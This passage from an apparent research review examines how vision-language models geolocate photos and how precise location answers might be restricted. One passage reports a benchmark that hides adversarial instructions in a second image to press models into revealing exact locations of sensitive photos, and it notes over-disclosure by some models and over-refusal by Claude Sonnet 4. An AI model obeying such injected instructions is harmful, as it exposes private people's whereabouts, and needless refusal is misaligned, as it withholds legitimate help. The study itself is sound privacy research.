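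A language model then judged how well a VLM's explanation matched an expert's. Precision is the average score of the VLM's points when the judge compares each with the expert's full list. Recall is the average score of the expert's points when the judge compares each with the VLM's list. The overall score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table gives average F1 scores out of 100, with country accuracy for comparison.

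| Explanation from | F1 | Right country |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 56.7 | 90–97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.4 | 64.4% |
| A language model told the location but not shown the photo | 18.1 | – |
| An expert, but for a different scene | 1.9 | – |

Experts scored only 56.7 when compared with one another because different sets of clues can lead to the same country. A gap between a VLM and an expert therefore does not prove that the VLM's reasons were wrong.

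Qwen3-VL-8B named the right country for nearly two thirds of the scenes, but its explanations scored only slightly higher than those written without the photo. It must have used much more information from the picture than its explanations mention. GPT-4.1's explanations scored highest among the VLMs, but its country accuracy was the lowest of the five proprietary models, so better explanations do not reliably accompany better answers. The judge's scores differed from human graders' by about 12 points on average, so the small differences between the leading models mean little.

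In some explanations, models treat a shared clue as if it were unique to one place. For a photo taken in Czechia, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a white roadside post with an orange reflector as "the most definitive piece of evidence" that the location was Germany.

Because the experts' explanations usually stop at a country or region, the benchmark provides almost no evidence about street-level answers.

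### How much landmarks help

*From Pixels to Places* depends less on models' stated reasons, because it relates what is in a photo to whether the model got the answer right. Each model labelled every photo as indoor or outdoor; as urban, suburban, rural or natural; and as a street, building or scenery. It also recorded any landmarks. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how each label changes the odds of naming the right city.

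Landmarks, urban settings and street scenes raised the odds for nearly every model, while rural, natural and indoor scenes lowered them. This is consistent with models recalling known places, since cities have more landmarks and more people photograph cities. But cities also have more signs, which a model could use without remembering how the place looks.

A second regression used the labels to predict the distance error. On the street photos, they explained at most 17% of the variation in the error's logarithm, so these broad labels leave out most of what makes a photo easy or hard to locate.

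The landmark label is also flawed because models are more likely to call a building a landmark when they recognise it, so the label partly reflects the recognition it is supposed to explain. Models also report landmarks at very different rates. Claude 3.5 Haiku reported one in 99.7% of photos, compared with an average of 41.8% for the others.

Another of the study's test sets shows what can happen when a photo contains few clues to its location. It consists of 2,929 photos of US businesses and sights that visitors uploaded to Google Maps. For many of them, the models guessed a longitude near the middle of the country, although the true locations were spread from coast to coast. *From Pixels to Places* suggests that vegetation, climate and the sun's angle reveal latitude but that few visible features reveal longitude. If so, the general cues in these photos could narrow the search to a band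 across the country but not to a place within it.

The regression on correct answers covers only cities, so it cannot show whether landmarks help more with precise answers than with broad ones. Wu and colleagues compared photos with and without famous landmarks at several levels of geographic precision, using 1,779 photos from four collections. Software picked out prominent objects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each was globally famous and whether the photographer had meant to show it. The same model then estimated where the photos were taken.

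| Accuracy | Famous landmark | No famous landmark | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 km | 30.8% | 16.1% | 52% |
| Within 25 km | 82.3% | 55.2% | 67% |
| Right city | 73.0% | 48.3% | 66% |
| Right state | 84.0% | 58.9% | 70% |
| Right country | 93.9% | 87.9% | 94% |

Street-level accuracy was about half as high on photos without a famous landmark as on photos with one, while country-level accuracy was only 6% lower in relative terms. This is close to what the remembered-places view and the intermediate position predict. It also fits a weaker version of the one-skill view, in which landmark photos are easier and country-level accuracy is near its ceiling.

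Photos with famous landmarks made up about 40% of the collection but more than half of the street-level successes. Recall of famous places therefore explains much of the precise geolocation in this collection. The share would be much smaller on random street views, which contain few landmarks.

Gemini 2.5 Pro still placed about one in six of the other photos within 1 km. Some of these probably show less famous places that it also remembered, and others contain legible names. The comparison cannot separate such cases from real inference about an unfamiliar street. It also relies on Gemini's own judgement of which places are famous, so a landmark that Gemini doesn't know is unlikely to count. Two people checked a sample of the photos that Gemini had marked as showing landmarks and agreed with 86.7% of its labels.

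When a famous landmark was in view, the model placed 82.3% of photos within 25 km but only 30.8% within 1 km. A tower or mountain can be visible from many kilometres away, and a model may identify a building but give inaccurate coordinates for it. Accuracy at 1 km may therefore understate how many places a model recognises.

### Editing clues out of photos

Landmark photos differ from other photos in many ways besides the landmark. Editing a photo and testing the same model on both versions removes this problem. The existing studies aim to protect privacy rather than investigate how models work, which limits what their results can show.

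GeoCloak, the protection method that Wu and colleagues developed, repeats a cycle of up to 20 rounds:

1. One AI agent lists the clues in the photo and guesses the location.
2. A second agent edits the clues, beginning with small ones that reveal a lot. It may change the text on a sign, erase an object or add a misleading one.
3. When a clue is too large to edit, such as the architecture of the whole scene, the second agent can add noise designed to mislead image-recognition networks.
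4. The cycle stops when the first agent no longer names the right country, provided that the main subject still looks the same.

Wu and colleagues left out photos dominated by famous landmarks and tested the rest on 11 combinations of models and prompting methods. Editing the photos and adding noise lowered average city-level accuracy from 41.2% to 9.9%. For the strongest combination, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 13.8%. They report that the edits alone also gave strong protection against geolocation.

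Small, local details therefore matter a lot in ordinary photos. In one example, the most revealing clue is a little sign on the floor in Khmer script, which places the scene in Cambodia. Such a sign can help at every level, since the script indicates the country and the words may identify a shop or street. Editing out the sign removes both general and place-specific information, so a fall in city accuracy doesn't show which kind the model had used.

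The edits can also add false information. GeoCloak often replaces a sign or postbox with one typical of a nearby country, so a wrong country guess doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge of the real place. Because the cycle continues until the model gets the country wrong, the method is also a poor test of whether precise geolocation fails first.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, tested a different method at several distances, using everyday photos and street views with five commercial VLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make small changes throughout each photo. GeoCLIP guided these changes so that its numerical representation of the photo came to resemble that of a false location. The changed photo looks almost the same to a person.

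Accuracy at 1 km fell below 5% for every model. Wang, Li and colleagues say that almost invisible changes are enough to hide the street and city, but that hiding the region or country often requires visible edits. For those cases, they had the generator repaint the two most informative parts of the photo, which reduced accuracy to 0% at the region level and 20% at the country level.

Precise geolocation was thus easier to disrupt, as the remembered-places view and the intermediate position predict. But the 1 km score would probably fall first on any view. If a change to the photo moves every guess by 50 km, street accuracy drops to almost zero and country accuracy at 750 km barely changes, whether the model has one store of knowledge or two. The separation was also incomplete, since some errors exceeded 2,500 km. The almost invisible changes must therefore have made the country-level guess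 wrong for at least some photos.

Wang, Li and colleagues compared their method with three older ones that alter the pixels directly. One of these, ReasonBreak, matches blocks of the image to misleading concepts to disrupt a model's reasoning from broad areas to narrow ones. The older methods had a different effect from the new one, working reasonably well at 750 and 2,500 km but much less well at shorter distances.

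That can happen even though a guess more than 750 km off is also more than 1 km off. For example, a hypothetical model could place every photo within 750 km and half of them within 1 km.

| Effect of the changes | 1 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% |
| Half the guesses, chosen at random, move to another continent | 25% | 50% |
| Every guess moves by 50 km | 0% | nearly 100% |

The first kind of change is better at hiding the country where a photo was taken, while the second is better at hiding the street. This difference comes from how the changes mislead the model, and it would be the same however the model stored its knowledge of places.

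A cleaner experiment would edit two copies of each photo. In one, neutral material would replace names, landmarks and distinctive buildings. In the other, it would replace vegetation, road markings and regional building styles. Researchers would then measure how often the model placed each copy within 1 km of the true location and in the right country. If the first edit reduced only 1 km accuracy and the second reduced only country accuracy, the model would be using different clues for the two answers. If the second edit also reduced 1 km accuracy, particularly for photos showing common names, that would support the intermediate position.

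## Whether precise place knowledge can be found in a model and removed

Editing a photo can show which clues a model uses, but researchers have to examine the model's activations to learn how it stores its knowledge of places. If street-level and country-level information sit in different parts of the activations, a developer could try to remove only the street-level information by targeting the parts that hold it.

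### Reading a location from activations

At each layer, a model represents a photo as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe predicts the photo's latitude from a weighted sum of these numbers, and its longitude from a second sum with different weights. Researchers choose the weights that give the smallest squared errors on photos with known locations, with a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from fitting quirks of those photos. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model. Because the probe is so simple, good predictions suggest that the activations already contain location information in an accessible form.

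The usual score for a probe is R²:

R² = 1 − (the probe's total squared error ÷ the total squared error from always guessing the average location)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does only as well as guessing the average scores 0. A probe can do worse than guessing the average on photos it was not fitted to, which gives it a negative score.

Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, fitted probes to models not trained specifically for geolocation, some trained on images alone and others on images and text. The test photos came from a landmark collection and from Flickr, and software sorted the Flickr photos into 40 groups by content. R² reached 0.8 for landmarks and streets. Across all kinds of photo, it averaged above 0.4 for the larger models trained with text, but mostly below 0.3 for models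 trained only on images. The probes found very little location information in close-ups of objects and food.

Some of this knowledge seems to come from training with text. CLIP's small version did better on average than DINOv2-giant, a much larger model trained only on images. The models trained with text could also locate photos of signs and writing to some extent, but the others could not.

What a probe finds also depends on the question put to the model. When Locatelli and colleagues gave the models a photo without a question, the location signal faded in the later layers of some of them, and Gemma's R² became negative. When they asked for the latitude and longitude, the signal lasted much better, and Qwen2.5-VL's R² for landmarks reached 0.88. A probe can therefore miss knowledge that a model would use if asked the right question, which is a problem when using probes to check whether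 unlearning has worked.

### Why a high R² says little about streets

R² compares the probe's errors with how widely the photos are spread. Suppose the latitudes of a worldwide set of photos have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, or about 2,220 km. The table shows the R² a probe would need for its root-mean-square error in latitude to match each standard radius.

| Typical error in latitude | R² needed |
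|---|---|
| 750 km | 0.89 |
| 200 km | 0.992 |
| 25 km | 0.9999 |
| 1 km | 0.9999998 |

On this assumption, Qwen's R² of 0.88 corresponds to a typical error of about 770 km in latitude alone. Longitudes are usually more spread out, so the same R² allows larger errors in longitude.

The R² score would also barely change if the model lost its street-level knowledge. If every predicted latitude moved 50 km north or south at random, R² would fall from 0.88 to about 0.8795, even though none of the photos previously placed within 1 km of their true location would still be that close.

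A probe can also fail to find precise knowledge that a model has. Locatelli and colleagues used 5,000 photos from each source. Spread evenly over land, 5,000 photos would give one per 30,000 square kilometres, about the area of Belgium, so the probe had no examples near most streets. If a model stores a café's address as an association that becomes active only when the café's name is legible, a probe fitted to photos of other places is unlikely to detect it.

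These probes mostly measure regional knowledge. Locatelli and colleagues also trained five of the image models further to name the country in landmark photos. Accuracy ranged from 15% to 36%, and the models ranked in the same order as they had on R².

An older study of text-only models came closer to comparing scales. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes to the activations that Llama 2 models produced for the names of places around the world, in the United States and in New York City. The probes had a much worse fit for New York than for the world, but the scores are not directly comparable because R² measures error relative to how spread out the places are. In a city where places have a standard deviation of 10 km, an R² of 0.5 means a typical error of about 7 km. That is far smaller than the error behind a worldwide R² of 0.88, but still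 too large to identify a street. A text model is also given the place's name, whereas a VLM has to recognise the place first.

A better test for VLMs would fit probes to photos from one city at a time, hold out whole districts, and report errors in kilometres. If the probes still worked in the held-out districts, the model would have something like a street map. If they worked only on new photos of familiar places, the model would more likely have memorised a list of places.

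### Whether location has its own part of the model

Locatelli and colleagues also tested how many of the numbers in a model's activations a probe needs. For the Qwen models, the 10% with the largest weights (about 205 of 2,048 numbers in the smaller model and 358 of 3,584 in the larger one) were enough to reach 90% of the best score. Across all the models tested this way, about 40% of the numbers gave nearly the full score. Location information is therefore fairly concentrated, which Locatelli and colleagues think could make it possible to edit.

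This method may be unsuitable for restricting precise geolocation, though, because a worldwide probe relies most on the numbers that best distinguish continents and countries. Deleting those numbers would be more likely to damage regional geolocation than to remove only street-level knowledge. They may also carry other information that varies with location, such as climate or language.

Another of their experiments changed the activations directly. They took the half of the activation values most relevant to location from Qwen's processing of a photo of the Trevi Fountain and put them into its processing of a photo of the Step Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt. The model then described the picture as "the Step Pyramid, Rome, Italy". The change altered the location but not the monument's name, so the two can be separated, at least in this example. But the city and the country changed together, so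 the result doesn't show whether precise knowledge can be separated from regional knowledge. In longer answers, the model sometimes repeated itself or mixed up the two places.

Sparse autoencoders may be better suited to the question. These are networks that rewrite a list of numbers using only a few active units at a time, in the hope that each unit will stand for one recognisable thing. Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026), in *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, applied them to three location encoders. In one, Climplicit, they found separate units for rainforest in the Amazon basin, deserts in Australia and archaeological sites in the Middle East, each covering a large region.

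GeoCLIP's location encoder was harder to break down. The few active units reproduced only half to two thirds of the variation in its codes, compared with more than 90% for SatCLIP and Climplicit. GeoCLIP's codes, unlike SatCLIP's, also helped Wei and colleagues' system find streets. Fine local detail may therefore be the hardest part to split into clean units, although the encoders differ in other ways too. Researchers could apply the same method to a VLM to look for units that respond to a single café and test whether switching them off affects the country the model predicts.

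### What unlearning has achieved with people

Probes show what information is present in a model, but finding out whether a developer can remove street-level knowledge and keep the rest requires trying to remove it. No published experiment appears to have made a VLM unlearn precise locations and then measured its regional accuracy. In their October 2026 overview of defences, Wu and colleagues list refusals, moderation of the model's output and changes to the photo, but not unlearning. The nearest evidence concerns single facts, people and unsafe content.

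ROME, a method published by Meng and colleagues in 2022, treats the weights of one layer in a text model as a kind of lookup table in which a pattern for a subject retrieves facts about it. A small change to those weights made a GPT model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model went on to write about the tower as if it stood there. This supports the idea that some places are stored as separate facts. But the edit changed the tower's country as well as its city, so it does not show that street-level knowledge can be removed while country-level knowledge is kept.

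Recent work on VLMs mostly tries to make them forget people. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, wanted a model to stop identifying a person but still describe what the person is wearing. Their method has two steps:

1. They find a pattern which, when added to photos of the person, makes the model say that it doesn't know who this is.
2. They retrain the part of the model that processes images until the original photos produce the same internal features as the photos with the pattern. A constraint limits changes to the parameters that matter most for recognising other people.

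Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUSE*, train hardest on the words in an answer that identify the person. They find these words by replacing the face in the photo and measuring which words become less likely. Both studies used MLLMU-Bench, a test about fictitious people whom the models had learned about in extra training. The table shows the percentage of classification questions answered correctly before and after the models unlearned 5% of the people.

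| Method and model | Forgotten people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| AIM, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 39.2 → 35.2 | 39.0 → 38.1 |
| AIM, Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.0 → 53.6 | 69.0 → 66.4 |
| CUSE, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.2 → 11.2 | 60.7 → 60.5 |
| CUSE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.4 → 13.6 | 68.3 → 66.2 |

CUSE's result on LLaVA, a large loss on the target and almost none elsewhere, is close to what a developer would want for places. By contrast, gradient ascent, a much simpler method that trains the model away from the correct answers, reduced accuracy in Ding and colleagues' tests to about 38% for the forgotten people and about 37% for everyone else.

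AIM removed much less knowledge on this benchmark. On another, which scores exact keywords, its accuracy on the people targeted for removal fell from 93.3% to 30.0%, but its accuracy on other people also fell, from 100% to 76.7%. Its main strength was preserving ordinary vision. When Lee and colleagues asked LLaVA about visible details in photos of the targeted people, such as whether someone wore glasses, 82.7% of its answers meant the same as before, compared with 66.2% for the best of the other methods in that comparison.

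### Damage that standard tests miss

A model can score well on the people it should remember and still be damaged elsewhere. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made LLaVA forget how to answer unsafe questions about images, then tested it on harmless tasks that shared a pattern with the forgotten answers. For example, if an unsafe answer gave step-by-step instructions, the harmless task might be to give step-by-step cooking instructions.

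RMU, a widely used unlearning method, blocked every unsafe request and hardly changed scores on two of three general vision benchmarks, but it lowered the average quality of answers on the harmless tasks from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10. You et al. call such losses knowledge holes. Their method kept the quality at 7.07 on LLaVA while still blocking every unsafe request, but on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B it raised the success rate of unsafe requests from 17% to 80%.

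The result shows that a model can lose something important and still pass the usual benchmarks. It doesn't show that forgetting one café would damage knowledge of the café next door, because the neighbouring tasks in this study shared a style of answer rather than a subject. Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* that existing methods often cause more visible harm by severely degrading general image understanding.

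It is also uncertain how much these methods remove. In CUSE, Ding and colleagues instruct a frozen copy of the original model not to reveal the person's details, then train the working copy to answer the same way without that instruction. AIM similarly trains a model towards saying "I don't know". In Bogen and colleagues' terms, both may be closer to suppression than to removal, even though they change the parameters. People can generally recover at least some of the knowledge a model appears to have unlearned.

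*LACUNA* (2026) planted personal details about invented people in known parameters to check whether unlearning changed the right ones. When even simple training was aimed accurately at those parameters, it removed the details better than the leading methods did and made them harder to recover. Nobody has identified the parameters that store knowledge of places, and the probing results don't locate them.

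### What carries over from people to places

CUSE's way of finding revealing words, at least, should be easy to adapt to geolocation. A researcher could replace a café's name in a photo with an invented one and see which words in the model's answer became less likely. The street and town probably would, but the country might not if the rest of the scene still pointed to it. Training could then concentrate on the street and town.

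The largest difference between people and places is that a person's identity is a discrete fact, while places merge gradually into regions. A model can lose one person's name without losing anyone else's, but if it loses one address in Ghent, it may infer the address again from what it has learned about the surrounding streets. If country-level and street-level geolocation are one skill, a developer who tried to remove that knowledge too would have no clear point at which to stop.

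Another difference is that the studies of people separate who someone is from what is visible in the photo, which is more like separating geolocation from scene description than separating the street from the country. A closer comparison would be a model that loses a person's name but retains their nationality. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this could be difficult. In the models they examined, questions about the same person produced similar activations, whether they were about a name or a workplace. A pattern they trained on four identity questions also made LLaVA refuse all the other identity questions they tried, and made Qwen3-VL refuse 85% of them. If questions about a photo's street and country are similarly linked, training a model not to identify the street could also stop it from identifying the country. This is only an analogy, but it favours the one-skill view.

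The two kinds of knowledge also come from different stages of training. The models learned about the fictitious people in extra training, and Lee and colleagues found that the separation between identity and visual perception came from that training, not from the original model. A VLM learns most of what it knows about places during its main training, from a vast number of photos and texts, and may store it in a less separable form.

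The amount of knowledge to remove is another problem. When Lee and colleagues doubled the share of people to forget from 5% to 10%, two simple methods that used only data about those people reduced all of LLaVA's MLLMU-Bench scores to zero, including those for real celebrities. Precise geolocation could involve millions of places. Removing them one request at a time seems impractical, so a developer would need training on a sample of places to generalise to the rest. Whether it would is part of the dispute between the two views.

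Work on object recognition has a more suitable structure. *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (2025) describes an attempt to make CLIP forget particular car models and dog breeds but not the broader categories they belong to. Each photo has a narrow label and a broad one, so a photo of a beagle is also labelled as a broader kind of dog. Streets could replace the narrow labels and regions the broad ones, although places are harder to sort into neat categories.

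### An experiment that could decide the question

The missing experiment would need thousands of new, unpublished photos and an open-weight VLM that can already place a fair share of ordinary photos within 1 km of where they were taken. It could work as follows.

1. Choose a set of places to forget in, say, 50 cities. Train the model on photos of them and on text about them, with the region as the most precise acceptable answer. The text matters because a model may know a shop by its name as well as its appearance. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) provides a benchmark for exactly this problem, testing whether facts unlearned in one form, such as text, are also gone in the other.
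2. During the same training, include examples of what the model should retain: the country and region of the same photos, the text on signs, descriptions of scenes, and precise locations in other cities.
3. Test the model on new photos of the forgotten places, on other places in the same cities, and on cities that the training never touched. If precise geolocation is a list of places, the other places should survive. If it is a skill, they should suffer too, at least in the same cities.
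4. Start again from the original model and try to remove regional inference instead. The training photos would show only general cues, such as vegetation and road markings, and the model would learn to give no useful answer about the country. It would be trained to retain the locations of distinctive buildings and shops.

The two runs should use the same number of photos and the same amount of training, and researchers should compare them at points where each has reduced its target score by the same proportion. Otherwise, they might mistake greater damage to the whole model in one run for a dependence between the two abilities.

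Each run needs accuracy scores at 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km, along with country accuracy and the share of photos the model declines to locate. Because a correct street also gives the right country, country accuracy should be reported separately for photos that the original model could not place within 25 km. With 2,000 photos in a group and country accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is a little under two percentage points, so a modest loss would be detectable.

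A drop in accuracy at 1 km without a drop at 750 km would not be enough to show that unlearning had selectively removed precise place knowledge. Wang, Li and colleagues produced that pattern without changing the model, by making nearly invisible changes to a small set of photos. GPT-5's accuracy at 1 km fell from 20% to between 0% and 3%, while its accuracy at 750 km did not fall. Its median error rose from 5 km to between 32 and 79 km. An unlearning experiment therefore needs a control that adds random noise to the model's activations until street-level accuracy falls as much as it does after unlearning. Unlearning would have to preserve more regional accuracy, or more of the model's other abilities, than the noise does.

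Researchers would also have to check that the model is not just leaving the street out of its answers. They could show it a photo, list four streets in the same city, and ask which is correct. A model that answers "I don't know" when asked to name the street, but chooses correctly from the list 60% of the time when guessing would give 25%, still has much of the knowledge. Probes fitted within each city would provide another check.

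Tests of other abilities should cover at least three tasks: naming landmarks without being asked where they are, copying out the text on signs, and describing scenes. The experiment should score naming separately from locating, because anyone who has a landmark's name can look up its address. The Step Pyramid example suggests this is possible. The results from You and colleagues are a reason to add harmless tasks that resemble the forgotten ones, such as giving directions from a map supplied with the question.

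Applied to this design, the three positions' predictions about removal become more specific.

| Result | Separate knowledge | One skill | Intermediate position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget places: street accuracy elsewhere in the same cities | Mostly survives | Falls | Mostly survives, except where places share names or layouts |
| Forget places: country accuracy | Survives | Falls | Falls a little, mainly for interiors and landmarks |
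| Remove regional inference: street accuracy on ordinary photos | Survives | Falls | Falls |

The second row distinguishes the one-skill view from the other two, and the third distinguishes the intermediate position from fully separate knowledge. The second row matters most to a developer who wants to restrict only precise geolocation.

If even one method removed street-level knowledge from a VLM and left its regional accuracy intact, that would show that the two are separable in that model, at least in one direction. If every method damaged both, the result would be harder to interpret, because the knowledge could be shared or current unlearning methods could be too crude to separate it. Trying several methods, and including a target that should be easy to isolate, such as the fictitious people, would help distinguish between these explanations.

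## Whether limiting precise answers avoids the capability cost

Until someone runs that experiment, researchers can only argue about how much capability a model would lose if developers removed either kind of location knowledge. Developers can also leave the knowledge in place and limit what the model discloses, and researchers have measured some of the drawbacks of doing so.

### What each removal would damage

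In one of Mendes and colleagues' test conversations, GPT-4V answered that a photo of a food truck came from the United States because the signs were in English and the prices in dollars. When the user asked about the menu, it added that the phone number's 504 area code belongs to the New Orleans region and that charbroiled oysters are typical of the city's food.

To name the country, GPT-4V had to read the signs and know where people pay in dollars. A developer who wanted to prevent that answer would have to damage its reading, its knowledge of currencies or its ability to combine the two. A model can also place a photo by knowing where people write in Khmer, where eucalyptus grows and where cars drive on the left, but it needs the same facts to answer ordinary questions about languages, plants and driving abroad.

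Identifying the city depended on knowing which region has area code 504, a narrower fact that few other questions require. Removing that fact from a model would do little harm. But people rely on such facts when they ask a chatbot for a restaurant or a route, so removing millions of them could make the chatbot much less useful.

The table compares the likely damage to six tasks. Every entry is an argument, not a measurement.

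| Task | If regional inference goes | If precise place knowledge goes |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the language on a sign | At risk | Mostly safe |
| Identify a plant and the climate it needs | At risk | Safe |
| Explain a local road sign | At risk | Safe |
| Name a landmark | Mostly safe | At risk |
| Check where a news photo was taken | At risk | At risk |
| Give directions from a photo of a street corner | Mostly safe if the user names the city | At risk |

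News verification needs both regional and precise geolocation. If a post claims that a photo shows Kyiv but the shop signs are in Arabic, regional inference is enough to raise serious doubt. Confirming that a photo shows a particular square in Kyiv takes precise knowledge. Restricting precise answers would therefore make it harder for fact-checkers to confirm true claims than to reject false ones.

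The benefits for navigation also rest mostly on argument. *Charting New Territories* (Roberts, 2024) suggests that models able to interpret photos and maps could help with routing and localisation, and Privacy International mentions robotics. Photo geolocation is usually unnecessary when a phone has a GPS signal, so it would mainly benefit people and robots without a signal. Grainge and colleagues doubt that VLMs are suited to disaster response, urban planning or environmental monitoring, because the models they tested in 2025 did badly on ordinary street scenes. If that is still true, restricting precise geolocation would have little effect on those fields for now.

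The argument supports restricting precise geolocation rather than regional geolocation, because regional clues have so many other uses. It gives weaker support to the claim that removing precise knowledge would do little harm to a model's other abilities. Withholding precise answers could avoid that harm, since a model that keeps its knowledge of a landmark can still name it and explain its history.

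### Moderating a conversation

In 2024, Mendes and colleagues built an early system for withholding precise locations. They divided location information into five levels: country, city, neighbourhood, the name of the exact place, and its GPS coordinates. An administrator chooses the level to protect. For a photo of a café in Ghent, protecting the city level means the system should allow "Belgium" but block "Ghent", the neighbourhood, the café's name and its coordinates.

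A second model, the moderator, enforces the choice. For each reply, it receives the photo, the conversation so far and the protected level, then checks whether the reply reveals anything new at that level or a finer one. If so, the system blocks the reply. Searching for place names would not be enough, because a reply can mention a city without revealing that the photo was taken there.

To train and test moderators, Mendes and colleagues paid people to question GPT-4V about 1,000 stock photos chosen to look like social media posts. The annotators recorded how much the model had revealed after each of its 4,072 replies. The researchers then counted two kinds of moderator failure across whole conversations: leaking protected information and withholding information that the administrator had allowed.

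GPT-4V and trained versions of the smaller model LLaVA moderated about equally well at the three coarser levels, with F1 scores of roughly 0.8 out of 1. GPT-4V was given only a prompt. The trained moderators did 10% to 15% better at catching the names of exact places. Most of the open models that were only prompted barely beat random flagging. Each level needed its own trained moderator, because a single model trained on all five performed poorly.

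These models are now old, but the design still has an advantage. A separate moderator leaves the main model unchanged, so it cannot damage the model's ability to read or its knowledge of plants. Users lose only the replies that the moderator blocks.

However, someone has to choose the level of precision, and Mendes and colleagues had in mind an administrator or the photo's owner. The owner might be a travel influencer happy to reveal exact locations or a private person posting from near home. When a stranger uploads someone else's photo to a chatbot, the owner cannot choose the level.

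### Letting the photo set the level

Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, tested whether a model can infer from the photo itself how precise its answer should be. They based their benchmark, VLM-GeoPrivacy, on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information is acceptable when it follows the norms of the setting. A tourist posing at a landmark probably doesn't mind people knowing where the photo was taken, but a protester might.

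They started from more than 100,000 photos in public collections and used a small VLM to find those with sensitive features, such as people, political events, personal information or private spaces. After checking by hand, they kept 1,200. Human annotators answered seven questions about each photo:

- whether the place is visually distinctive;
- whether the photographer meant to capture the location, and whether they meant to capture an activity;
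- whether people's faces are visible, and whether those people were with the photographer;
- whether the photo contains location clues that the person sharing it probably overlooked;
- how much a VLM should disclose.

The last question has three possible answers. At level A the model should decline or give only a broad location, such as a continent. At level B it may name the country or city, and at level C it may give the exact location. Level A is the guidelines' default when a photo shows children, unlawful acts or politically sensitive events. Two annotators separately labelled a trial set of 200 photos, and their agreement on the level was high (0.83, where 1 is perfect).

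Yang and colleagues asked 14 models where the photos were taken and compared the detail in each answer with the human label. They also pressed nine of the models for more detail in two ways. One asked for the country first, then the city, and so on. The other hid adversarial instructions in a second image. The table gives the percentage of photos for which each of four models disclosed too much or too little.

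| Model | Plain question: too much | Plain question: too little | Step by step: too much | Adversarial: too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6 | 7.1 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| o3 | 38.9 | 11.4 | 60.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.5 | 22.0 | 51.3 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5 | 39.2 | 18.1 | 9.6 |

None of the 14 models matched the human label for more than half the photos. GPT-5 usually erred by disclosing too much and Claude Sonnet 4 by disclosing too little, but their overall accuracy was similar, at 45.3% and 49.3%. A model that always gave an exact location would disclose too much for about 60% of the photos. Under adversarial prompting, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini came close to that rate, so they were giving an exact location almost every time.

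Claude Sonnet 4's caution reduced its accuracy. It placed 13.5% of photos within 200 km of their true location, compared with 48.6% for GPT-5. Part of that gap may come from scoring, since Yang and colleagues counted a refusal as the largest possible error, and an answer naming only the country would often fall outside the 200 km radius. Even so, a model that declines to answer withholds the region along with the street, which is a much broader restriction than developers would need to protect precise locations.

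GPT-4.1-mini over-disclosed less often than the larger GPT-4.1, which had an over-disclosure rate of 44.0%. Yang and colleagues think smaller models may be less confident in their location estimates and so decline more often. A low over-disclosure rate can therefore reflect weak geolocation ability rather than good judgement about privacy.

The labels also allow a rough test of the simplest policy, which is to name the country or city for every photo and nothing finer. Of the 1,198 photos still available, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) count 485 at level A, 240 at level B and 473 at level C in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*. The simple policy would match the annotators for only 20% of photos, disclosing too much for the 40% at level A and too little for the 39% at level C. It would never reveal an exact location, though, so its privacy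 errors would be milder than GPT-5's. The photos are unusually sensitive by design, so level A would be less common in everyday use.

Some users lose useful help even when the model gives the response this benchmark counts as correct. One of Yang and colleagues' examples is a photo of a protest at the parliament in Kyiv, for which the model is supposed to refuse. A journalist checking whether the photo really shows Kyiv would need the answer that the benchmark counts as a violation. The photo alone doesn't show whether the user is a journalist or a police informer.

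### Steering the model towards the right level

Some models are better at identifying the right level than at answering at that level. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the guidelines and asked it to choose among the three levels, it chose the right one for 64.7% of photos. When it simply answered the location question, its answers were at the right level about 19 percentage points less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar gap, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not.

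Chen and colleagues looked for the same gap inside four small open-weight models. They fitted a linear probe to each model's activations just before it began its answer, to predict which of the three levels the annotators had chosen. The probes were right for 54% to 59% of the photos, compared with 28% to 47% for the models' own answers. Always choosing level A would be right for 40% of the test photos. The models' activations therefore contain useful information about how much to disclose, but their answers often don't reflect it.

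The three levels also lie roughly in order along one direction in the activations. In each model's best layer, the cosine similarity was 0.55 to 0.93 between the step from level A's average activation to level B's and the step from level B's to level C's, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

Chen and colleagues used this to build a method that first chooses a level (the "route") and then steers the answer towards it. The method works on activations at individual tokens, the words or word fragments in a model's input and output.

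1. Run the photo and question through the model, and record the activations at the last token of the question, before any answer.
2. Average these activations separately for the training photos at levels A, B and C. Find the direction from C to B and the direction from B to A, scale them to equal length and add them. The result is one axis, on which a higher position means that the model should disclose less.
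3. Find where a new photo falls on this axis and compare its score with two cut points.
4. Separately, collect the model's ordinary answers, have another model judge how much each one disclosed, and average the activations for each level. Subtracting the B average from the A average gives a push towards saying less. Subtracting the B average from the C average gives a push towards saying more.
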